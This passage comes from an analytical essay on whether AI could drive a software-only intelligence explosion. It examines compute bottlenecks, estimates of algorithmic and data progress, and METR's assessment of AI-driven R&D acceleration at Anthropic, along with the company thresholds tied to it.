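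Interconnects also argues that AI companies won't give AI researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Compute is scarce inside every leading company, and most of it goes to improvements that are fairly certain to work. A fixed stock of chips would increase competition for compute. AI researchers would have to prove that their experiments were worth more than the other experiments, training runs and customer use they displaced.

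Extra chips or labour also can't shorten some experiments beyond a certain point. As in Trammell's argument about parallel work, researchers have to wait for one result before planning the next test. This wait would limit the pace of an explosion even if σ were above 1.

Recent reports from OpenAI support both sides. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes compute as a limiting factor that "may become more important over time as other bottlenecks diminish". The number of experiments per active experimenter was higher in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. This rise coincided with greater use of coding agents, as one would expect if AI labour let people get more out of their chips. But OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a great deal, so these figures don't show what would have happened with a fixed supply.

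### When chips move between uses

OpenAI has at least shown that it will use a much larger share of its research chips to run AI models that assist its staff. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute used for coding inference (running models that write and test software) was 100 times as large in July 2026 as six months earlier. Over the same period, OpenAI's internal use of AI agents rose about 22-fold, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads or writes).

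The 100-fold figure doesn't show how much compute moved away from experiments, because OpenAI gave no starting level. The original share can't have been more than 1%. If total research compute had stayed the same, a rise from 0.1% to 10% would have taken about a tenth of the compute used for experiments and other work, while a rise from 0.01% to 1% would have taken about a hundredth. OpenAI cautions that these figures don't measure research progress.

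The shift provides some evidence about σ. If having too few experiments already held research back and labour couldn't replace them at all, a company would gain nothing by moving chips from experiments to coding agents. OpenAI evidently expected to gain something, but it could have been making up for a shortage of human engineers, and because its total compute was growing, it may not have had to cut experiments. By mid-August its agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation.

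Shifts like this make "fixed compute" ambiguous, and they can also raise the ceiling on research speed. If the 100-chip company from the first section moved all 30 chips serving customers to experiments, it would have 70 for experiments instead of 40. With a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling would rise from 32 to 56 times today's pace, even though the company had no more chips in total. It can make this change only once, but the higher ceiling could matter a lot for a year's progress.

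Compute can move quickly from one use to another. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The number assigned to reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concludes that compute that can't go to one use will tend to go to another.

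AI labour creates a further difficulty because it runs on the same kind of chips as experiments. A company can hire more human researchers without reducing the compute available for experiments, but if its total compute is fixed, adding AI researchers leaves less for experiments until better software reduces the compute each one needs. The formula instead holds E constant while L grows. Tadepalli leaves the division of compute between AI labour and experiments to future research. A full answer would need to include it, since the best division changes as software improves.

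### Experiments that would measure σ

Data on past spending can't settle the dispute, because wages, chip prices, model sizes and software all changed at the same time. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress they make. If researchers with a tenth of the compute find nearly as many useful improvements, experiments are less of a bottleneck than sceptics think.

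A trial of that kind measures the value of compute, but σ also depends on what happens when labour changes. Cunningham and colleagues want trials that vary both. A company could give some teams extra AI labour, others extra experiment compute, others both, and others neither. If extra labour helps much more when a team also gets extra compute, the two are complements.

A trial would need large changes in labour or compute to distinguish between values of ρ. According to the formula with equal weights, doubling labour alone speeds up research by 41% if ρ is 0, by 40% if ρ is −0.2 and by 33% if ρ is −1. No realistic trial could distinguish the first two, although adding labour can speed up research without limit if ρ is 0, but only to 32 times today's pace if ρ is −0.2. With 100 times the labour, the predicted speeds are 10, 6 and 2 times today's pace, which are much easier to tell apart. Surveys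 that ask managers to imagine twice the staff or twice the compute have the same problem. AI labour makes a hundredfold increase possible for a small team, which was never practical with people.

A trial lasting a few weeks could find a low σ even if labour could replace many experiments in the long run. Teams that suddenly receive 100 times their usual labour may waste most of it until they learn to organise their work differently. Companies could partly correct for this by repeating the trial after teams had adapted.

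A trial with small models would also not show whether the improvements work in frontier models. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose testing algorithms at several sizes to see how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. This would address the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions more directly than another estimate from wages and chip prices. But the largest tests need as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could run them.

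## How software progress is measured, and whether it depends on scale and data

The yearly rate of software progress, which most of the definitions use, also depends on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. If research effort triples each year, for example, r is about 0.37 when software efficiency rises 1.5-fold a year and about 2.1 when it rises tenfold. Published estimates of the rate span that whole range, partly because the data are poor and partly because the estimates measure different things.

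### Training compute for a fixed result

The usual baseline for software progress, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. Each result gives a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, on one of two standard collections of writing. They fitted an equation relating the loss to the model's size, its training data and the date, and used it to calculate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given loss fell. It halved about every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8x a year.

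The 95% interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to gains of 1.8x to 5.3x a year. Anson Ho, who led the work, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026 and gave a much wider interval of 1.5x to 64x, based on updated data. The equation also assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation can't separate the effects of compute and methods on the loss. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make true growth as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

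Another approach is to pick a level of ability and measure how quickly the training compute used to reach it falls from one model to the next. This needs fewer assumptions but leaves few models to compare. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving at that rate for a year, software would become about 240 million times as efficient.

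Loss on a fixed text also misses most of the work developers do after the main training run. Later estimates use benchmark scores, which capture some of that work, and most are higher. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's time-horizon study gives about 3.5x a year. The statistical method behind the ECI gives 6x, or 10x to 20x with alternative calculations, and Aaron Scher's median estimate is 16x. Ho's best guess for all of training is about 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

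Even these estimates only partly cover post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. This gap could make the estimates too low. They could also be too high, because developers train models to do well on benchmarks, which may raise scores faster than general ability.

### The price of a fixed score

The cost of running models has fallen faster still. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates that vary more. The price of reaching a given level of performance fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level, and the cost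 of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but 3.2-fold on another.

Tadepalli's efficiency condition depends on how efficiently models run, but the price of running them can fall for reasons other than better software. Chips get cheaper, sellers accept lower profit margins, and companies use their chips more of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much chip performance as a year earlier and competition halves the price charged for the same computation. A 13-fold fall in price would then reflect only a 4.6-fold gain in efficiency.

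Part of the remaining gain can come from using more compute for training. A developer can train a small model for much longer than would be efficient if only training compute mattered, which reduces the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates that leading models are overtrained by up to 100-fold relative to the Chinchilla rule. If the stock of chips is fixed, the extra training would take compute from other uses.

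The price of reaching a benchmark score that models reached last year can fall without the best current model getting cheaper to run. If research needs the best model, thousands of cheap copies of an older one may add little to it.

| Quantity measured | What stays fixed | What can lower it | Estimated yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a given loss | The test text and the loss | Better architectures, training methods and data | About 3x |
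| Training compute for a given benchmark level | The benchmark score | The same, plus some post-training and data aimed at the benchmark | About 3.5x to 20x |
| Compute across all of training | General capability | The same, with all post-training included | 10x (Ho's best guess) |
| Price of a given benchmark score | The benchmark score | Better software, cheaper chips, lower margins, longer training of small models | About 13x |

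### Gains that grow with compute

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions responsible and at first could explain very little of the gain.

The researchers took a small modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. No single change doubled training efficiency. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of network, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so estimates that multiply the gains from individual inventions can be far too high. Even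 with generous allowances for inventions the researchers couldn't test, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they compared networks at several sizes. Loss fell faster with added compute for Transformers than for LSTMs, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.067. Each tenfold increase in a Transformer's training compute therefore multiplies its advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4. In their experiments, the advantage was about 8-fold at one performance level and 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated that by 2023 the switch to early Transformers gave a 352-fold advantage.

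The other large gain, about 3.7-fold by 2023, came from the Chinchilla rule. Developers had previously made models too large for the amount of data they learned from, which lost more efficiency as training runs grew. Everything else contributed only a further 2.6-fold or so, for a total gain of roughly 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on compute account for 88% of the total.

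Progress therefore looks much slower at small scale. For models trained with 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by today's standards, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold, or 1.3x a year, compared with about 2.1x a year at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues give the study's rates as 1.5x at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. These are somewhat higher than the rates implied by the study's revised version, but the gap between them is similar.

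The largest networks in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the estimate assumes that the results for LSTMs hold over about five further orders of magnitude of compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain would range from 485 to almost 36,000, even with the curves fixed to match the measured results at 10^16 operations. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain throughout that range. LSTMs might also scale better if they were better tuned, since researchers have spent far more effort tuning Transformers.

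Evidence from other models is mixed. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that three improvements useful at any scale together made a small version of GPT-2 about 3.5 times as efficient, whereas the Transformer made large models 10 to 50 times as efficient. But Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was much larger than Gundlach and colleagues' test networks, but far smaller than frontier models for most of those years.

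Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may even have understated the role of scale. They treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a constant factor of two. Two other papers estimate gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that increase with compute. However, the 20-fold estimate is for the smaller training run, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

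### What would happen with fixed training compute

Two simple equations show why this matters for a software-only explosion. In both, C is AI capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The usual assumption is

C = A × T

Better algorithms then raise capability in proportion, however much compute the developer has. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme case of scale dependence:

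C = min(A, T) × T

Here "min" means whichever of A and T is smaller. Better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to make use of them.

| | A | T | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms 100 times better, same compute | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms 100 times better, compute doubled | 10,000 | 200 | 2,000,000 | 40,000 |

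In the middle row, automated researchers have made a huge advance, but under the second equation capability doesn't change. In the bottom row, doubling the compute makes capability four times as high, but only because the extra compute lets the company use more of what it already knew. A researcher who assumed the first equation would divide 40,000 by 200, get 200 for A, and wrongly conclude that software had doubled since the start.

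Something similar can happen in real data. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, all built in the same way. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but if the gain from mixture-of-experts is constant, it doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

This limit is separate from the shortage of experiments, which slows the search for better algorithms. Limited training compute reduces how much those algorithms help once researchers find them, so a company could run every experiment it needed and still gain little from the results.

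The truth presumably lies between the two equations. The measured difference in exponents rules out the first as an exact rule, but it doesn't show how much progress would remain at fixed compute. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks progress could be half as fast, which would halve r and "could very plausibly block" an explosion. The rates of 1.5x and 2.5x imply a slightly larger reduction, which would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.53.

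Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute. Developers had little reason to look for algorithms that would need far more compute than they could ever get, which may be why nobody knows of an architecture that would produce superintelligence if enough chips existed. If compute stopped growing, researchers could concentrate on getting more out of the existing supply.

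That seems likely to recover some of the lost progress, but academics and small companies have long had good reason to look for improvements that work with little compute, and the gains at small scale still appear modest. Ho similarly argues that if large gains at fixed compute were easy to find, people would probably have found them already. But automated researchers might find what people couldn't. Ho also notes that AI improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if nearly all progress depends on scale.

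Forethought adds that scale dependence makes past progress a less reliable guide, because it could overstate or understate future progress. Each new level of compute may make different algorithms worthwhile, so an explosion that began with much larger training runs than today's could have more discoveries available than the historical rate suggests, even if compute then stopped growing.

A company with a fixed stock of chips could also move some of them from experiments to final training runs. These runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so the shift could provide a large one-time increase in training compute.

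### How much of the progress comes from data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares two families of open models, Llama 2 and the later Qwen3. Their architectures and training methods are almost identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge numbers of artificial exercises in mathematics, coding and general knowledge that resemble benchmark questions.

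Millidge based this on experience in the field and proposed testing it by training old and new kinds of model on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran a small version of that experiment a year later. They used a published model design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 operations per training run. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest data, while the newest model design made it only 3.7 times as efficient as the oldest design. Both changes together improved efficiency about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the product of the two separate gains.

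The result supports Millidge, but it may not apply to frontier models. A small model can't learn as much, so careful selection of its data matters more. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering the data eventually does harm as compute increases. Patel and Han also point out that better model designs made large training runs possible by preventing failures that don't occur in small ones. Their experiment doesn't measure that benefit.

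Data probably explains the high estimates of software progress better than it explains the original threefold rate. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary text. Practice on exam questions would do little to improve those predictions, but it would directly raise estimates based on benchmarks.

Some gains from data also don't improve the most capable models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation alone also doesn't produce a model better than the best teacher. An estimate of software progress that includes distilled models can therefore show rapid gains while the most capable systems stay the same.

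Better data could drive an explosion only if AI could keep improving the data without people. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements came from trying different datasets and seeing which produced better models, something automated researchers could do. Ho thinks better training environments might even be enough for an explosion if gains from data don't depend on scale. But Patel and Han's datasets were mostly different selections from the same collection of web pages, and selecting from a fixed collection can only improve the data so much.

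In reply to the objection that AI would run out of useful data, Davidson argues that AI shouldn't need more data of the same kind, because software progress includes learning more from the data a company already has. The quality of data is a more serious problem. Companies currently improve it by collecting the work of human experts, but once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to produce better examples itself. New techniques will also be a problem, because AI has learned about Transformers from millions of explanations and programs written by people, and nothing comparable will exist for a method that AI has just invented.

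Davidson expects both problems to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating, because they would make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose successive doublings of software would have taken 30, 27 and 24 days. If data problems make each one take 50% longer, they take 45, 40.5 and 36 days, and progress still accelerates.

This holds only if the penalty stays roughly constant. If it grew by 15% with each doubling, each doubling would take about 3.5% longer than the last, and progress would slow. Creating good data might well get harder as AI improves, because AI would have to use scarce compute to think through each example. Reinforcement learning already produces better-than-human data in areas where AI can check its answers, but it is much less clear whether it can do so for choosing research directions. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled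 the length of an explosion, but he is relying on judgement rather than measurement.

### Diminishing returns and the choice of axes

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam makes a broader case against an explosion. He argues that AI progress shows sharply diminishing returns, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that there are no signs of runaway acceleration. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself.

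As with chess ratings, whether returns look diminishing depends partly on which axes one plots. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to a model's ECI score, so going from 10 units of compute to 100 adds as many points as going from 1 to 10, but takes ten times as many extra units. The score therefore flattens out when plotted against compute, but forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. If we instead measure capability by the exponential of the score, as Cunningham and colleagues do, it rises about 90-fold every time compute doubles.

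A flattening curve is weak evidence against an explosion. The need for exponentially growing resources is also weak evidence against one, because AI labour could grow exponentially too.

The choice of axes doesn't affect Naam's estimate of the feedback loop, however, because the loop's strength is the same on any capability scale. Naam estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to reach a strength of 1, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2. That is close to the 0.18 implied by the METR respondents' estimates of AI's value and the 0.10 implied by Redwood Research's guess. If Anthropic's reported fourfold uplift were correct and counted in full, the loop would only need to be about 1.8 times as strong. The disagreement is mainly about how much AI helps researchers, so new graphs of benchmark scores won't resolve it.

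### Measurements that would separate software, scale and data

Researchers could settle much of this with larger versions of experiments that already exist. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose isolating the contribution of data. The most useful measurements would be these:

| Measurement | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| Old and new model designs trained on old and new data, with equal compute | Better algorithms from better data |
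| The same comparison at several scales, up to near the frontier | Gains available at fixed compute from gains that need more |
| Compute used for training and post-training since 2024 | Software progress from growth in compute |
| Time on one type of chip needed to reach a fixed score | Efficiency in running models from cheaper chips and lower margins |
| Results from new data, artificial data and repeated use of old data | Gains that can continue from gains that use up a limited supply |

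The comparison across scales matters most for the dispute about fixed compute, but it would have to include post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning also probably works better at larger scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has published a clean measurement of this.

A company could also test directly whether software progress depends on scale by training a new model every few months with the same amount of compute, while its researchers improved everything else. If those models improved nearly as fast as the company's frontier models, scale would matter less than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. The company would also have to record how much it spent on experiments and data, since spending on either could grow even while training compute stayed fixed.

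AI companies probably have some of these comparisons already. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, which OpenAI could know only by testing them at both. Forethought's researchers have argued for publishing such data.

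## How each definition reads the speed-up measured at Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine unpublished internal records for eleven weeks to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

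Anthropic's stock of chips grew during this period. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The measured speed-up is therefore not direct evidence of what software alone would do, and how much indirect evidence it provides depends on the definition.

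### What METR measured

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

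The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny lists these results:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

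The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. The wider range comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The first is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later growth look too fast. The second is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's data may be the better guide. METR also notes that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

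The case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models. In spring 2026, the evidence for an acceleration was mostly one model, Mythos Preview, which appeared to represent six months of progress in two. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and an unusually large training run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos. Adding the later internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made a lasting change in the trend more plausible.

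METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is much less certain about what did. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

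AI progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast on three of the four measures it examined. That change coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and inference compute. A faster trend at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of a feedback loop until researchers rule out another new training method as the cause.

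### The redacted evidence

METR may have had evidence that does this, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

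Outsiders can examine the AECI analysis, but by itself it is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a threefold one. Most of the reasons for choosing "about two" from that range, and for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI, are unavailable to them. Not everyone on METR's team agreed on the estimate of "about two". The redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

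METR disclosed two other facts that affect how much trust to place in its judgement. One member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

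Capability grows both because researchers improve software and because training compute grows. Suppose each used to add 5 points a year to a model's score, for a total of 10. If the total is now 20 and compute still adds 5, software must be adding 15, three times as much as before. If software had contributed two-thirds of the old progress, software progress would need to be 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

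Software progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and experiment compute stays on its previous trend, labour has to grow by a factor equal to the square of the desired speed-up, which is about 4 to 9.

The last step is that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs more and more labour just to maintain the new pace. Its human workforce is growing at roughly the old rate, so the extra labour has to come from AI. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about tenfold after several months of faster progress. Cotra compares this uplift to putting researchers in a bubble where they experience ten days for every day outside, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

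The third step is the least certain because it depends on r, the returns to research effort. Suppose software used to triple each year and now improves 2.5 times as fast, and λ is 1, meaning that extra effort loses nothing to parallel work. The initial uplift would have to be about 6. After three months at the new pace, it would have to be about 14 if r is 1, but about 9 if r is 2. Cotra's tenfold figure is within this range, and Cotra says a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

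### Other evidence on labour uplift

Cotra points out that tenfold is close to what Anthropic's staff report. Staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls in October, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

In spring, Anthropic's staff reported a 4x uplift, while Redwood Research guessed 1.55x. If staff overstated the October uplift by the same proportion, the 12x figure would fall to between 4x and 5x. That would still be a large increase in six months, but it would support the low end of Cotra's range.

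Kwa (2026) makes another estimate from the amount of code produced, assuming that researchers spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If the two kinds of work are equally important, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. This estimate depends little on how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, an eightfold rise in code implies a very large coding speed-up, which frees a lot of time for other work. If they are easy to substitute, the coding speed-up is smaller, but researchers spend more of their time coding.

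However, AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people may write programs that hardly matter to the research. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Adjusting for the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026, and others at METR disagreed. Taking the same square root of Anthropic's less reliable 45-fold figure for the third quarter gives 6.7.

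### How much credit goes to research compute

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 28 November 2026) challenges the assumption that compute for experiments followed its previous trend. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has more to gain from testing them, so it should also allocate more compute to experiments. Tadepalli argues that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

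The argument uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The table applies the model to a 2.5-fold speed-up in software progress. It gives labour and research compute as multiples of what they would have been on their earlier trends. Labour here means the effective labour of people using AI, and research compute means the compute used to test ideas.

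| Case | Labour | Research compute | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stays on trend | 5.3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Compute runs at double its trend | 3.0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Compute rises as much as labour | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Threefold labour, without the extra compute | 3.0 | 1 | 1.8 |

Doubling research compute multiplies progress by 2^0.45, or 1.37. To reach a 2.5-fold speed-up, labour then needs to contribute a factor of only 1.83, which takes a threefold uplift instead of the 5.3-fold uplift needed with constant compute. The same speed-up could therefore reflect very different amounts of help from AI.

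Tadepalli's estimate corresponds to the third row, in which the company raises research compute in proportion to AI's uplift. Labour and compute then share the credit 55 to 45, the ratio of their exponents. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% unexplained. If research compute only doubled relative to its trend, as in the second row, AI's share would be about 53%. The claim that AI's share is less than half therefore requires compute to rise nearly in proportion to AI's uplift.

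Anthropic might not have adjusted so fully if extra chips were hard to get. Barlark reports that Tadepalli considered this possibility. AI would account for the full 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli accepts that extra compute probably gets more expensive, which would raise AI's share, but finds such a slow adjustment very unlikely because dividing compute is one of a leading AI company's main concerns. A labour exponent of about 0.9 would also bring AI's share much closer to METR's figure, but AI companies spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests that labour's exponent is below 0.55.

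There is little public data on what Anthropic did, as opposed to what it had reason to do. Its total spending on compute rose about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2026, which is very fast but shows no obvious departure from trend. That total includes compute for customers, so research compute could have grown faster or slower than the total. METR's statement about training compute doesn't show how fast research compute grew, because experiments can use more chips without final training runs growing any faster.

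One of the researchers METR interviewed said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute still were. This fits Tadepalli's account of why a company would want more research compute. But compute could also have been short because Anthropic had not been able to expand it enough.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates compute. Such figures going back to 2024 would test Tadepalli's argument directly if they separated compute for experiments from compute for training and for running AI researchers. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

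METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. Anthropic might not have wanted the extra research compute if AI hadn't made its researchers so productive. Tadepalli thinks METR may therefore have credited AI with the whole effect, including the part that came through compute. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a software-only explosion has no extra chips, so evidence for one has to exclude the part that came through compute.

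In the last row of the table, a threefold uplift from AI makes software progress 1.8 times as fast as before, assuming research compute keeps growing at its old rate. Kwa estimates that compute has recently tripled each year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year. If research compute stopped growing and AI's uplift stayed at three, software progress a year later would be only about 1.1 times as fast as before. A software-only explosion would need AI's uplift to grow quickly enough to make up for the lost growth in compute.

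### Company thresholds

METR's finding is most directly relevant to Anthropic's own threshold, which requires double the fastest rate the company had previously sustained, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

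Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the measurement doesn't exactly match the threshold. METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, so the ratio would be smaller if Anthropic had sustained a faster rate at some point in that period. The threshold also concerns overall capabilities, while the AECI covers only tasks with clear answers. However, the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, which makes the threshold easier to cross.

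The requirement that AI be the cause matters more. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, with METR's 80%, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, but with Tadepalli's 44% the figure is 1.4. Anthropic's policy separates AI's contribution from faster growth in compute, so Anthropic would need to specify how it counts extra research compute that became worthwhile only because of AI.

Kwa pointed out in July that research could accelerate a great deal before this rule applied. In Greenblatt's model, AI has to raise labour about 3.5-fold to double research progress. If compute also grew eightfold over the two years this took, the combined research input would be 5.1 times as large, although AI's contribution alone would only just have doubled progress.

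The answer is clearer under a definition that requires full automation. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic had therefore not reached recursive self-improvement by its own definition.

### Years of progress in one year

Bot Mutiny describes the AECI estimate as roughly two years of progress at the past rate, made in the last year. Davidson and Houlden's lower threshold is three years, and every AECI estimate falls below it, even the highest across methods.

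Different baselines complicate the comparison. Davidson and Houlden measure a year of progress at the 2020 to 2024 pace, but METR's comparison period begins in March 2024 and includes the rise of reasoning models. If progress in that period was already twice as fast, the year to October 2026 contained nearly four years of progress at the 2020 to 2024 pace.

A larger correction goes the other way, because the test allows no new chips. If software and training compute each contributed half of past progress, and training compute kept growing as before, then it supplied 0.5 of the 1.9 years of total progress, counted at the recent pace, and software supplied 1.4. If Anthropic also expanded research compute in proportion to AI's uplift, Greenblatt's model implies that software would have supplied roughly 0.9 years without that expansion. That is far from an explosion under this definition, but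 Davidson and Houlden were forecasting the first year after full automation, and research was only partially automated in the year measured here.

### The strength of the feedback loop

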